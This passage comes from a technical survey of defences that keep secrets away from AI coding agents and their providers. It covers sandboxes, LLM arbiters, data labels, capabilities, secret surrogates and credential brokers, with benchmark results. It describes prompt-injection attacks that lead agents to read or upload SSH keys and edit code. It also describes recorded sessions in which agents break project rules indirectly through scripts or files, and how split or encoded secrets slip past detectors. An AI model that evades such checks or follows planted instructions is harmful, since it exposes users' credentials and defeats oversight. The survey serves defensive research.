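A file access check still can't determine why a program is reading a file, and it usually doesn't track where the contents go after it allows the read.

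### Asking about the file instead of the command

YoloFS, the file system that Zhong and colleagues built, sits between the agent's commands and the real disk. It assigns each path one of five policies: allow, deny, ask, read-only, or "write-ask", which permits reading but asks before a change. A path without its own rule takes the policy of the nearest folder above it. A developer could allow the project folder, deny the .env inside it, and have YoloFS ask about everything else in the home directory.

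The researchers call their method progressive permission, because the developer doesn't have to write all the rules in advance. A read goes through these steps:

1. A program tries to open a file, and YoloFS looks up the nearest rule.
2. If the rule allows or denies the read, YoloFS applies it at once. If the rule is "ask", YoloFS pauses the program and shows the developer the path, the operation and the program's name.
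3. The developer allows or denies the read, either once or as a lasting rule.
4. The program resumes with the file or with an error. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS denies the read.

YoloFS lets the developer loosen or tighten a rule at any time, and the change applies from the next access. Many sandboxes can't do this. A container fixes its view of the disk at launch, and Landlock, a Linux sandboxing feature, lets a running program add restrictions but not remove them. The agent can't change the rules itself, because the kernel recognizes programs running inside YoloFS and rejects their requests to do so.

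Zhong and colleagues used 112 routine tasks to test how much this interrupts people. Each task was a single operation, such as reading, copying or deleting, on a path inside the project, outside it or behind a link. An automated driver operated each agent through its normal terminal interface and always chose "allow", with "don't ask again" where available.

| Set-up | Tasks completed | User interactions per task | Tool calls per task |
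|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 | 2.9 |

YoloFS more than halved the number of permission prompts in Claude Code, mostly by allowing everything inside the project. Prompts there fell from 0.8 per task to zero, while those outside the project fell only from 1.1 to 0.9. In the tested configuration, the agent could therefore read a .env file in the project folder without a prompt, as it can in most harnesses by default. Listing a folder didn't need permission even outside the project, so confidential file names could still reach the provider.

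The test measured friction but not secrecy, because its driver always answered "allow" and so withheld nothing. How often real developers would refuse access to the right file is unknown. They would at least see the path of a file such as an SSH key, which is easier to judge than a long command. The researchers told the agents to use shell commands to make the harnesses comparable, so a developer who keeps the built-in read tool should check that its reads go through YoloFS too.

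YoloFS's other main features deal with damage to files. It holds all changes in a staging area until the developer accepts them, and it takes a snapshot after each command so the agent can return to an earlier state. In 11 tasks where a routine command destroyed or overwrote files as a hidden side effect, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, it treated the changes as normal, but they were still in the staging area, where a developer could reject them.

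Neither feature helps once a secret has been disclosed. If a command prints a password and the agent then restores an earlier snapshot, the files revert, but the harness has already added the password to the transcript. Only the permission check can prevent this, because it runs before the read.

### Letting a model judge each system call

AgentBouncer avoids most permission prompts by having a language model decide whether to allow an access. The kernel pauses each relevant system call and passes it to AgentBouncer, which first looks for an earlier decision in the same session and then for a match in a list of 60 generally safe accesses. If it finds neither, the model, called the arbiter, receives the user's task, the agent's explanation, the tool call and the requested access. It judges whether the access is safe and whether the task needs it. The less necessary the access seems, the more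 confident the arbiter must be that it is safe.

Joos and Pradel combined 85 attack goals with four ways of delivering them: text planted in the prompt, a malicious tool, a malicious script already on the machine, and a repository whose tests launch the attack. Without protection, 338 of the 340 attacks succeeded. With the AgentBouncer defense, 36 (10.6 percent) succeeded. The agent solved 72.9 percent of ordinary tasks with the defense and 71.5 percent without it. The defense caused only 0.25 percent of the agent's harmless tool calls to fail.

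These are good results against attackers, but AgentBouncer is not designed to keep secrets from the provider. In its threat model, the provider is trusted and does not misuse or expose sensitive data sent to it. If an agent opens a configuration file because the task calls for it, and this sends a password to the provider, the arbiter is not supposed to stop it.

The arbiter can also create a new way for secrets to reach a provider. AgentBouncer passes web requests through a proxy that decrypts them and gives their contents to the arbiter to judge. Suppose the arbiter has allowed a malicious test to read an SSH key, and the test then tries to upload the key without printing it. The arbiter may well refuse the upload and keep the key from the attacker. But if the arbiter runs on a remote model, that model's provider has already received the key, which would not otherwise have appeared in the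 transcript. Running the arbiter locally would prevent this.

### Labels that follow the data

A read restriction has a gap when a permitted program copies a secret into another file. ActPlane, which Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, describe, addresses this with labels. The kernel attaches a label to any program that reads a marked file and passes it on whenever data could have moved. For example:

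1. A test program reads .env and receives the label "from .env".
2. It writes a log, and the log receives the label.
3. A script opens the log and receives the label too.
4. The script tries to connect to an outside server, and a rule against labeled connections blocks it.

A program also passes its labels to every program it starts, so the agent can't get rid of a label by running a command through a script. A label records only that information might have flowed, so a log containing nothing but "all tests passed" gets the same label as one containing the password.

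To test the system, the researchers took 38 rules from the instruction files of real projects and made five recorded sessions for each. Two sessions obeyed the rule, one broke it directly, one broke it through a script and one broke it through a file that looked harmless. A session counted as correct if the agent finished permitted work undisturbed, or went back to following the rule after breaking it.

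| Control | Violations corrected (of 114) | Permitted sessions left undisturbed (of 76) |
|---|---|---|
| Text patterns on tool calls | 38 | 48 |
| A language model judging each tool call | 44 | 48 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 75 |
| ActPlane | 86 | 58 |

ActPlane's advantage came mainly from the indirect violations, which the other controls could mostly not observe. Without its explanations, ActPlane detected almost as many violations (75 percent, compared with 77 percent), but the agent usually didn't change course after a bare error. For secrets, the detection rate matters more than the agent's response, because a blocked read protects the file either way. A miss rate of 23 percent is high for protecting secrets. Most of the misses came from the rules, which a language model had written from the projects' instructions. After the model revised the rules once using the missed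 cases, detection rose to 95 percent.

An ActPlane rule that protects a secret should use the "block" response, which refuses an operation before it happens. The "kill" response ends the program only after the operation, when the program has already read the file.

The threat model doesn't mention the provider, though labels could in principle cover exposure to it. If the label on a test's output carried over to the harness, a rule could block the harness's next connection to the provider. But labels normally last for the whole session, so the agent could no longer reach its model. The developer would need a way to remove the label from harmless output, which again means deciding what the output reveals.

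### Capabilities held by the harness

CapScope checks tool calls in the harness. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) defines a capability as a pair (*e*, *φ*). The effect type *e* is read, write or execute, and the scope predicate *φ* is a test of the call's arguments. A tool call may run only if the agent holds a capability with the same effect type whose test accepts the arguments. The harness stores the capabilities outside the model's context, so text that the model reads can't add to them.

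For files, the test is whether the path lies in an allowed folder, and CapScope resolves the path before comparing it. Suppose an agent holds a read capability for /work/app/src:

| Requested path | Path after resolving | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| /work/app/src/parser.py | /work/app/src/parser.py | allow |
| /work/app/src/../.env | /work/app/.env | refuse |
| /work/app/src/settings, a link to the .env | /work/app/.env | refuse |
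| /work/app/src-old/keys.py | /work/app/src-old/keys.py | refuse |

All four requested paths begin with "/work/app/src", so a simple text comparison would allow all of them. In the second row, the two dots mean "go up one folder", which leads out of src. The last path leads to a different folder, src-old, so the comparison has to match whole folder names.

CapScope limits the agent's permissions before the agent reads any file contents. A separate model call receives the developer's request and the names of the project's files, and predicts which permissions the task will need. The harness checks the prediction and fixes those permissions as the maximum. When the main agent hands part of the work to a subagent, the subagent gets only a subset of them. A subagent that runs tests may have no write access, so malicious instructions in the test output can't make it edit source code.

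The researchers ran five small Python repairs with malicious instructions planted in five kinds of places, three times for each combination:

| Control | Attack carried out (of 75) | Repair completed (of 75) | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 72 | 145 s |
| One fixed policy | 46 | 70 | 140 s |
| One policy per task | 33 | 68 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 | 68 | 316 s |

The model still proposed the malicious action in 34 of the 75 CapScope runs, so the low figure was due to the enforcement, not to a more careful model. However, the test used only one model, and the attacks were unwanted writes and commands, not attempts to read secrets.

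Bouras and colleagues say that CapScope is not a confidentiality mechanism. Its read capabilities restrict the read tool, but the agent can also run search commands, which may look outside the allowed folders. The evaluation also allowed reads throughout the repository, so the agent could have read a .env file there. The model call that predicts the permissions sends the project's file names to that model's host.

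### File paths as typed values

Search commands are a problem for CapScope because they take a path as ordinary text. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by making the agent write its actions as programs in Haskell, whose type checker can forbid whole classes of behavior before a program runs. Their file-reading function accepts only a type of path value that the agent can't create from text. The surrounding program gives the agent a value for one folder, which the agent can narrow to a subfolder or file. If a narrowed path would lead outside the folder, for instance through a link, an error stops the program.

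With this design, a program can read a file, process it and write the result elsewhere without sending the contents to the model. The contents reach the provider only if the program puts them into the prompt of another model call. The file-access types don't prevent this, because a prompt is ordinary text.

Zhou and colleagues argue for this file-access design but don't measure it. They tested a related system that tracks where data came from, using simulated office-chat tasks. With its policies on, the system resisted all 735 simulated attacks for each of four models, but Claude Opus 4.8 completed 312 tasks under attack, compared with 557 without the policies.

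Coding would probably add another difficulty, because an agent that repairs software has to run compilers and tests, which are outside programs that open files in the usual way. If the developer gives the agent a function that runs those programs, the programs need their own sandbox.

### Access that ends with a subtask

The controls described so far decide what an agent may open, but an agent may need a file for only part of its work. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, which was built to withdraw access when the reason for it ends. In the paper's main example, an agent has to pass a timeout setting from one source file to another. It starts with access to the first file and its test. When it requests the second file, PORTICO finds a matching rule in the task's written contract and issues temporary handles for reading and editing that file. The handles stop working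 once the tests pass. Requests for a packaging note always fail because the contract doesn't allow access to it.

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, calls these permissions time-limited, but they end when an event occurs rather than after a set time. The event must come from a source PORTICO trusts, such as a test it launched itself or a decision by the developer, so the model can't extend its access by requesting more time.

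To isolate the effect of withdrawing permissions, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both finished all ten test runs. PORTICO then blocked all ten attempts to reread the file, while the other version allowed them all. In six further cases involving writes, PORTICO blocked every late write and the other version blocked none.

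Withdrawing access does little to limit what the provider sees, because a password that the agent has already read stays in the transcript. It protects only what the agent has not yet seen, such as a new password that the developer later adds to the same file. The agent's narrow initial access is more useful for protecting secrets, because PORTICO never makes a file readable unless a rule in the contract covers it.

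Starting with narrow access reduced the number of runs PORTICO completed. On 37 coding tasks that often needed additional files, it completed 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 under a fixed list of permissions. With the temporary permissions switched off, it completed only about a fifth of the runs.

### Measuring excess privilege

An agent that never tries to open a password file looks equally safe whether or not its controls would have stopped it. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, therefore ask the control directly. Their tool takes an ordinary task with a known solution, generates calls that the task doesn't need, and records which of them the control would allow. Each unneeded call *c* has a weight *w*(*c*) for the harm it could do:

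leakage = (sum of *w*(*c*) over the unneeded calls that the control allows) / (sum of *w*(*c*) over all unneeded calls)

The weights are 1 for a read or draft that affects only the user, 3 for a reversible action that affects someone else, 9 for an irreversible action that affects only the user, and 27 for an irreversible action that affects others or moves money. A second score, sufficiency, is the share of necessary calls that the control allows. A control that refuses every call scores zero on both leakage and sufficiency.

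In one task, the agent had to raise a rent payment to 1,200. With Claude Sonnet 5 making the decisions, a control called Progent allowed the correct call and three calls with wrong amounts. Another control, CaMeL, refused all four calls. A permission classifier allowed only the correct call. Across 97 tasks, two of the five controls tested had leakage scores within 0.009 of each other, but one completed 37 percentage points more of the tasks than the other.

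The weights need to change when a read can expose secrets. Suppose a task has 20 unneeded reads, weighted 1 each, and two unneeded payments, weighted 27 each, and a control allows all the reads but neither payment. Its leakage is 20/(20 + 54), or 27 percent. If one of those reads would send a password file to the provider, a weight of 27 would be more appropriate for that read, because the harm can't be undone and involves another company. Leakage would then be 46/100, or 46 percent, for the same behavior.

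Ajar's tests come from banking, travel, chat and office tasks, and the five systems it measured include none of those described above. Applying the method to coding would require a list of the files each task needs. Coding benchmarks typically supply a correct patch, which shows what files to change but not which ones the agent had to read first. Even in the existing tests, the benchmark can't confirm the labels for reads, because reading changes nothing that it could check, so Sharma and colleagues had to assign those labels from the list of tools each task requires.

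### Whether the designs distrust the provider

Only AgentBouncer's threat model states an assumption about the provider, and it is that the provider can be trusted. The others are mainly concerned with mistaken or manipulated agents. Some of them could still keep a file from the provider:

| System | Where it checks | Position on the provider | Can it keep a chosen file from the provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
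| YoloFS | file access by the agent's commands | not addressed | yes, with a deny rule, if all reads pass through it |
| AgentBouncer | system calls and web requests | trusted | yes, if a deny rule covers the file |
| ActPlane | kernel events, with labels | not addressed | yes, with a rule that blocks opening it |
| CapScope | tool calls | not addressed; disclaims confidentiality | only through the read tool |
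| Typed file access | the agent's program, before and during the run | not addressed | yes, if no path value covers it and no outside program can open it |
| PORTICO | tool calls | not addressed | yes, if no permission covers it and no allowed program reads it |

These answers are based on the designs rather than on tests, although a canary in the protected file would be enough to check them. Zhou and colleagues mention one system, GAAP, that tracks information flow to protect private data even from the model provider.

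### What enforcement costs

The systems that work in the kernel add little running time. YoloFS reads and writes files within 2 percent of normal speed, and ActPlane slowed a replayed agent session by 1.9 percent. AgentBouncer adds 47 seconds to each task and raises its cost by about a third of a cent. CapScope more than doubled the average running time, partly because agents kept retrying refused calls.

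Installation is harder. YoloFS runs as a kernel file system and ActPlane needs a privileged program to load its rules, so both require administrator rights, which the ordinary user in Roy's analysis lacks. AgentBouncer runs on an unmodified Linux kernel from 2021 or later. All three depend on Linux, so developers on macOS or Windows would have to run their agents in a Linux virtual machine. CapScope needs only a harness that can block a tool call before it runs.

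Every control also breaks some legitimate work. ActPlane interfered with 18 of the 76 permitted sessions in its main test. In two of CapScope's seven failed repairs, the predicted permissions left out the source file that needed fixing. YoloFS pauses a program until someone answers a prompt, so an overnight build that requests a new file will probably fail before anyone sees the prompt.

Someone also has to write the rules. Zheng and colleagues found that 74 percent of the enforceable instructions in project files depend on details of the project or task, such as which command runs the tests. A language model translated 607 instructions into ActPlane rules for about 3 cents each, compared with an estimated $11 for a software engineer. But the detection rates show that a rule can load without errors and still miss violations. PORTICO needs a contract for each task, and Santos-Grueiro did not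 measure how long writing one takes. YoloFS spreads the work over the session by asking the developer about files as they come up, though a tired developer may approve too much.

None of this shows how to handle a task that needs the protected file. YoloFS shows which program is requesting access, so a developer could allow the compiler a single read, but the compiler's error messages may then quote the file. ActPlane can distinguish between programs, so it could let the compiler open the file and block the agent's other commands from doing so. It could also label everything the compiler writes and keep the agent from opening it. But then the agent couldn't see its own build errors, because the labels can't separate a harmless message from one that quotes protected code.

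## Tests of replacing secrets before the transcript leaves the machine

A long build log may contain only one secret, and withholding the whole log also hides the rest from the agent. A local program can instead replace the secret with a surrogate value, which it swaps back for the real one only on the developer's machine. Chen and colleagues, who found hundreds of skills that print keys, say that redacting program output this way before it reaches the model is an open problem. Two benchmarks from 2026 measured how many secrets still get through, and their results differ widely.

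### Replacing a value and putting it back

Suppose a test prints the line API_KEY=ak_7Tq9mZ2x, and the agent later needs this (invented) key for a request to a test server. Replacement then works like this:

1. The harness captures the output, and a detector marks the key as a secret.
2. The replacement program puts a surrogate in its place and records the pair in a local table.
3. The harness sends the altered transcript to the provider.
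4. The model writes a command that contains the surrogate.
5. The replacement program checks the command and, if it passes, inserts the real key just before the command runs.
6. The command's output goes through steps 1 and 2 before it joins the transcript.

Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested the last two steps in *Protecting Private Values in Tool-Using LLM Agents via Recoverable Context Projection*, using agents that query medical records and search a shop. When they masked patient identifiers and never restored them, only 45 to 59 percent of the agent's queries ran. Restoring the values raised this to between 88 and 92 percent when the masking replaced only the sensitive part of each field. When it replaced whole fields, restoring the values barely helped, because the model had lost the structure it needed to write a query.

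The shop searches showed why step 6 is needed, because values masked earlier reappeared unmasked in the search results. Without a second round of masking, these values reached the provider in 6 percent of trials with one model and 23 percent with another. The second round's success depended on how it detected the values. Fixed rules cut the rates to under 1 percent, but when a small local model chose what to mask, the rates were 7 and 12 percent.

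The replacement itself can take several forms:

| Replacement | What the provider receives |
|---|---|
| Generic redaction | API_KEY=REDACTED |
| Typed placeholder | API_KEY=[API_KEY_1] |
| Format-preserving surrogate | API_KEY=ak_c4Rw8nYp |

With generic redaction, the model may treat the key as missing and try to fix that. The local program also can't restore the value if two secrets both become REDACTED. A typed placeholder solves the second problem but breaks any command or configuration file that expects a key in a certain format. A format-preserving surrogate looks like a working key, so the model can treat it as one.

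A program can pick such a surrogate at random and store it in a table, or it can compute one. *Prεεmpt* (2025) uses format-preserving encryption, which turns a 16-digit card number into another 16-digit number. Anyone with the encryption key can reverse it, so the key needs as much protection as a table. *BodhiPromptShield* (2026) warns that anyone who reads part of a table recovers the secrets in that part, and that reusing surrogates across sessions lets the provider link those sessions.

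Within a session, though, each surrogate has to stay the same. If it changed between requests, the model could mix up the values, and the altered history would no longer match the provider's prompt cache.

### Harness, file system or gateway

Xia and Park describe three places for the replacement step:

| Place | What it can alter | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | prompts, tool calls and tool output before they join the transcript | each harness needs its own integration |
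| File system | paths, at the moment a program looks them up | secrets in process listings or environment variables |
| Network gateway | the complete request, whatever its origin | little information about what a command is allowed to do |

The harness is the best place to restore the real secrets because it has the tool's name and arguments before the tool runs. It can also keep the secrets out of its own records. According to the *Redaction* page for Condukt, a toolkit for building agents, its harness removes the session's known secrets from tool results before saving those results to the session history.

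A gateway catches content that a partial harness integration misses. In a sample session from the documentation for *shim Guard*, a local proxy, the client copied an attached file straight into the prompt, where hooks couldn't inspect it, but the proxy found the file in the request. However, a gateway may need a certificate that lets it decrypt the developer's traffic.

KeyClaw, another local proxy, puts the real values back into the provider's response before the harness receives it. The provider never gets the secret, but the harness may save it in its plaintext session file or in a "don't ask again" approval. The next request will then contain the real value again, so the proxy has to detect and replace it every time.

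*Egress Gates and the Prompt Data Boundary* (2026) describes Hamza, an open-source gateway that replaces secrets with placeholders but doesn't process the model's responses. If the model uses a placeholder in a command, the command will presumably run with the placeholder still in it and fail.

The same practitioner's blog post reports that Codex version 0.147 removes common credential formats from command output before the model receives it. But the code change it cites is titled "Redact secrets from app-server command execution items", which may refer only to what the developer sees on screen. Running a command that prints a canary (a fake credential) and checking whether it reaches the model would settle this.

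Restoring secrets creates a risk of exfiltration wherever it happens. Malicious text could cause the agent to send a surrogate to an outside server, and a poorly designed restoration step would replace it with the real key on the way out. Xia and Park acknowledge that their system can't stop this kind of theft. *BodhiPromptShield* limits the risk by restoring values only for authorized tools. A broker, such as the vault that Kenney and colleagues tested, never gives the agent's machine a reusable key to restore.

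### What detectors find and miss

Replacement protects only the secrets that the detector marks. The detector's recall is the share of real secrets it marks, and its precision is the share of marked text that is secret.

Pattern rules look for known formats and, like the scanners run on saved approvals, often miss passwords that somebody made up. Trained models also use the surrounding words. Privacy Filter, a model small enough to run on a laptop, has a model card in which OpenAI (2026) reports results for secrets under several conditions:

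| Test text | Recall for secrets |
|---|---|
| Code containing credentials | 96.5% |
| Artificial sentences with a clue before the secret | 70.8% |
| Artificial sentences with a clue after the secret | 41.6% |
| The secret with no clue | 36.1% |

Code usually puts a variable name such as "password" just before the value, which may partly explain the high figure in the top row. A program that prints the same password on a line by itself removes that clue. Unusual spacing also lowers recall, which fell to 63.1 percent across all types of private data in one test.

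The 96.5 percent is calculated over tokens, the fragments into which a model divides text, so it isn't the share of secrets that the filter caught whole. If the filter marks all but the last few characters of a password, those characters still go to the provider. On the same code, the filter's combined score for precision and recall fell from 84 to 62 percent when a match counted only if its boundaries were exactly right.

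Its precision on code was 74.7 percent, so about a quarter of what it marked wasn't secret. OpenAI lists hashes and sample credentials among the likely false alarms. These do less harm when the local program can restore values, because a command that refers to a wrongly masked commit hash can still run with the real one.

A developer who already knows the secrets can have the program search for their exact text. Condukt does this for session secrets, and Hamza lets a company register its own values, such as customer numbers. An exact search can find a made-up password even if it follows no pattern and nothing around it suggests it's a password. It can't find a secret that nobody registered, and a very short password could match ordinary words throughout the code.

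Each detection matters because the same secret can appear many times in an agent's sessions. *Soei* (2026) examined five months of one developer's agent activity and found strings that looked like credentials in 16 of 45 sessions. Some were probably false alarms, but 11 sessions contained tokens that the detector matched with high confidence. These 208 high-confidence matches came from only five distinct tokens.

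Of the 1,326 log records with credential-like strings, 44 were the developer's prompts. The other 1,282 were the agent's messages and tool-call arguments, so the model had usually written the string itself. If a harness masks only tool output and misses a token once, the model can keep repeating that token in its text. The model would have repeated a substitute instead if the harness had replaced the token when it first appeared.

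### SlotGuard

SlotGuard (Xia and Park, July 2026) is the most complete test of the whole cycle on coding transcripts. It works mainly in the harness and treats paths differently from credentials.

For a path such as /Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf, the provider receives [REPO_ROOT_1]/legal/[SENSITIVE_DOC_1].pdf. The bracketed labels are typed slots. They hide the user, the company and the document's name, but the model can still tell that the file is a PDF in a legal folder. Each slot has an identifier that SlotGuard computes from the hidden value *v*, its type *τ*(*v*) and a key *k*ₛ that lasts for one session:

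*u*ₛ(*v*) = HMAC(*k*ₛ, *τ*(*v*) ‖ *v*)

HMAC is a standard function that scrambles its input with a key, and ‖ joins two pieces of text. A value keeps the same identifier throughout a session and gets a different one in the next, so the provider can't match identifiers directly across sessions.

SlotGuard replaces a credential with random characters in the same format, keeping features such as the length, prefix and alphabet. The provider learns the format and where the value recurs, but the random characters reveal nothing more about the real ones.

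SlotGuard keeps a table that links each hidden value to its stand-in for the rest of the session. It also records related forms of the value, such as a copy inside a longer string, a version split into pieces, a simple transformation or a later mention by keyword. It doesn't try to track paraphrases.

Before restoring a path, SlotGuard checks that the slot is in the session's table, has the expected type and leads to an allowed folder. It restores a credential only when a local tool call needs it, and passes the credential to the program without writing it to the transcript. If the model outputs a key that isn't in the table, SlotGuard leaves it as ordinary text.

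To test for leaks, Xia and Park planted 852 credentials in 200 artificial sessions:

| Method | Credentials leaked | Sessions with a leak |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 852 | 200 |
| Typed placeholders | 200 (23.5%) | 200 |
| Format-preserving surrogates alone | 200 (23.5%) | 200 |
| Full SlotGuard | 0 | 0 |

All 200 leaks in the middle rows were credentials split into pieces, one in each session. The simpler methods caught the other 652 but left every split credential in pieces that the provider could reassemble. The 23.5 percent is therefore just the proportion of split credentials that the researchers chose to plant. Both simpler methods leaked the same number, so SlotGuard's advantage here came from linking related forms, not from more realistic surrogates.

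Realistic surrogates matter for getting work done. This table shows the percentage of 200 short artificial tasks that four models completed:

| Replacement | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi-K2.6 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original text) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.5 |
| SlotGuard | 89.5 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 93.5 |
| Typed placeholders | 38.5 | 20.5 | 21.5 | 31.5 |
| Generic redaction | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

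With generic redaction, each model completed only 5 of the 200 tasks. Another test, based on tasks from a benchmark of office work, gave similar results: SlotGuard scored 87.5 to 95 percent and typed placeholders scored 27 to 37 percent. But in that test the model only had to choose the right file path, and the 160 items came from placing each of 40 paths in four folders. Neither test shows that an agent could finish a long repair with SlotGuard running.

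The perfect privacy scores also depend on the test data. SlotGuard removed every sensitive character from 9,229 artificial paths, but on 30 new file names its rules recognized only 40 percent of the sensitive ones. Adding a small local model raised recall to 100 percent, but precision fell to about 83 percent, judging by the paper's combined score. The model also takes about 0.7 seconds per pass, while the rules process a whole turn in 14 millionths of a second.

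SlotGuard's one known path failure came in a test of 24 deliberately awkward inputs, when it neither rejected nor neutralized a path outside the allowed folders to the SSH key of root, the computer's administrator account. Xia and Park haven't tested it on real sessions with naturally occurring secrets, or against somebody trying to reconstruct hidden values from context.

### LLM-Redactor

*LLM-Redactor* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, April 2026) tested single prompts instead of agent sessions. The researchers generated 1,300 samples from templates and annotated 4,014 sensitive passages in them. Three hundred samples were configuration files and snippets full of secrets, another 300 contained proprietary code, and the rest were prose about people and companies.

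They combined three methods. In local routing, a small model on the developer's machine answers simple requests, so those requests never leave the machine. Redaction uses pattern rules and a recognizer for names to replace sensitive text with typed placeholders. In rephrasing, the small model rewrites the prompt to remove identifying details, and the program discards the rewrite if fewer than 70 percent of the key technical terms remain.

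An exact leak means that an annotated passage reached the provider word for word:

| Method | Exact leaks, secret-heavy files | Exact leaks, code |
|---|---|---|
| Local routing | 24.2% | 59.9% |
| Redaction | 16.2% | 42.8% |
| Redaction and rephrasing | 21.4% | 30.1% |
| Local routing and redaction | 4.2% | 28.5% |
| All three | 3.6% | 12.3% |

A partial leak means at least four consecutive characters of a passage got through. Including partial leaks, the combined method's leak rate was 6.4 percent for secrets and 31.3 percent for code. Some partial leaks will be harmless fragments of common words.

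Most of the improvement for secrets came from routing. The small model answered 74.7 percent of the secret-heavy requests, so only 25.3 percent went to the provider. If redaction misses 16.2 percent of the secrets in those requests, the expected leak rate is 0.253 × 0.162, or 4.1 percent, close to the measured 4.2 percent. Rephrasing contributed little, and adding it to redaction without routing came with more leaks.

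A coding agent would probably benefit less from routing because its harness resends the whole transcript. If the local model handles the turn in which the agent reads .env but the next turn is too hard for it, the harness sends the file contents to the provider with that next turn, unless it keeps a separate history for local turns. Even with single prompts, the small model could answer only 38 percent of the code requests. For an agent that does most of its work with a remote model, the 16.2 percent for redaction is a better guide than the 3.6 percent.

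### Five secrets in one file

A .env file often holds several secrets. If a method misses each secret independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of five leaks is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵. That chance is about 59 percent for redaction (1 − 0.838⁵) and about 17 percent for the combined method (1 − 0.964⁵).

Independence is an assumption, and in practice misses are often related. A detector that doesn't recognize one password in a file may miss the others for the same reason, and routing keeps all five secrets local or sends all five requests' worth of text onward together. The true chance could lie anywhere between two extremes:

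| | Redaction | All three methods |
|---|---|---|
| Leak rate per secret | 16.2% | 3.6% |
| All five leak together or not at all | 16.2% | 3.6% |
| Independent misses | 59% | 17% |
| No file ever has more than one miss | 81% | 18% |

SlotGuard's test is an example of the last row. Its sessions contained an average of 4.26 credentials, and typed placeholders missed 23.5 percent of them. If the misses had been independent, about 68 percent of the sessions would have leaked at least one credential. Instead, every session leaked because the researchers had put exactly one split credential in each.

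The redaction rate itself is also uncertain. Elsewhere in their paper, Agyemang and colleagues give 24.4 percent for redaction of secrets, but their main results table lists that figure for redaction with random word changes. If 24.4 percent were correct, the estimate for five secrets, assuming independence, would be 75 percent.

### Why one study found no leaks

SlotGuard's zero and LLM-Redactor's 16.2 percent come from very different test data, so they don't show that one program is that much better than the other. In Xia and Park's sessions, even the baseline's pattern rules caught every credential that wasn't split. In Agyemang and colleagues' configuration files, many values had no fixed format. Used alone, their pattern rules caught all the Amazon access keys and bearer tokens but missed every password.

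The studies also count leaks differently. Xia and Park count a split credential as leaked if the provider could put it back together, while the exact matching in LLM-Redactor would miss it. SlotGuard's sessions have several turns, so it may recognize a value it has already recorded, whereas LLM-Redactor starts afresh with each request. A fair comparison would require running both programs on the same recorded agent sessions.

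The kinds of secrets that escape are fairly predictable:

- **Split secrets.** A program may print half a key on one line and half on the next, and neither half matches the pattern or the registered value.
- **Encoded secrets.** Web requests often carry a username and password converted into a single string of letters and digits. The original password doesn't appear in it, but anyone can decode it. A detector has to recognize the format or compute the encoded form in advance.
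- **Unusual secrets.** A company's own token format is in no public list of patterns, and a password such as "bluekettle" looks like a variable name.

Custom rules can help a great deal with unusual formats. In LLM-Redactor, 79.8 percent of employee numbers leaked before the researchers added one rule for the format, and none leaked afterward. But the owner can only add rules for formats they know about, and a real transcript may contain others.

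### Why code resists substitution

An agent has to see an algorithm's steps to repair it, and replacing names in the code leaves those steps visible to the provider. The 12.3 percent figure from LLM-Redactor's code test doesn't measure this exposure, because the annotations covered items such as function names, database layouts, project names and embedded credentials. A method could score zero on the test and still send the provider a complete, working algorithm with different names.

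In *Teaching Code Agents to Ask Without Leaking Private Code*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran a small agent locally on 500 software repairs, let it ask a remote model for advice, and measured names and code in its questions separately. A program that replaced private names with placeholders cut the average number of names per question from 4.42 to 0.97, but the average number of five-token sequences copied from the source code fell only from 8.4 to 6.0. These averages are rough because the agent asked for advice in only about 23 of the 500 runs with placeholders.

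Current models can work with renamed code, which is convenient for the developer but bad for secrecy. In *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*, Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026) disguised short functions in five ways, including renaming and adding code that never runs, and had models translate them into Python. GPT-4.1 translated 92.9 percent of the original functions correctly and 90.0 percent of the disguised ones. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a weaker model, fell from 71.8 to 59.6 percent. The functions came from a well-known benchmark, so the models may have recognized some of them, and a large private program could be harder to follow.

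If a remote model can translate disguised code, the provider can use a model to learn what the code does, so an owner whose secret is the method gains little from hiding the names. Recovering the original names is a separate problem, and *More Context, Mixed Results* (2026) calls research on doing this with language models nascent. Stronger disguises would protect more but make the model less useful, unless the computation itself hides the text from the provider. *NOIR* (2026) attempts this by running the outer parts of the model locally.

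Jiang and colleagues trained the local agent to describe its problem without quoting the code. For example, it might ask about "a user-scoped cache key" that collides between customers, without giving the key's name. They kept a rewritten question for training only if it contained fewer private names and the repair still succeeded when they replayed it with the new answer. Without the replay check, the trained agent solved 22.4 percent of the repairs instead of 40.6 percent, probably because it learned to leave out necessary details.

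With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the adviser, the trained agent disclosed 1.20 private names and 5.9 copied sequences per question, about the same as the placeholder program. It solved 37.6 percent of the repairs, up from 25.3 percent for the untrained agent working alone. But the trained agent solved 36.2 percent without an adviser, so nearly all of that gain came from training, not from the adviser.

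## Tests of credential brokers that let an agent use a secret it never holds

A surrogate keeps a credential out of the transcript, but malicious text may still trick the local program into restoring the real one for an attacker. A credential broker is a trusted component that adds the credential to a request after the request leaves the agent's process, so the model and the programs it runs can use the credential without holding it.

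### One request through a broker

Suppose an agent needs the list of open bugs in a private GitHub project, and GitHub requires a token. With a broker, the request goes through these steps:

1. Before the session, the developer stores the token with the broker and specifies that it may go only to api.github.com.
2. The model writes a command that asks GitHub for the list. The command contains no token, or only a placeholder.
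3. The harness runs the command, and its network traffic goes to the broker, which runs outside the agent's sandbox or on another machine.
4. The broker compares the destination with the developer's rule. If they don't match, it adds no token.
5. If they match, the broker adds the real token and sends the request to GitHub over an encrypted connection.
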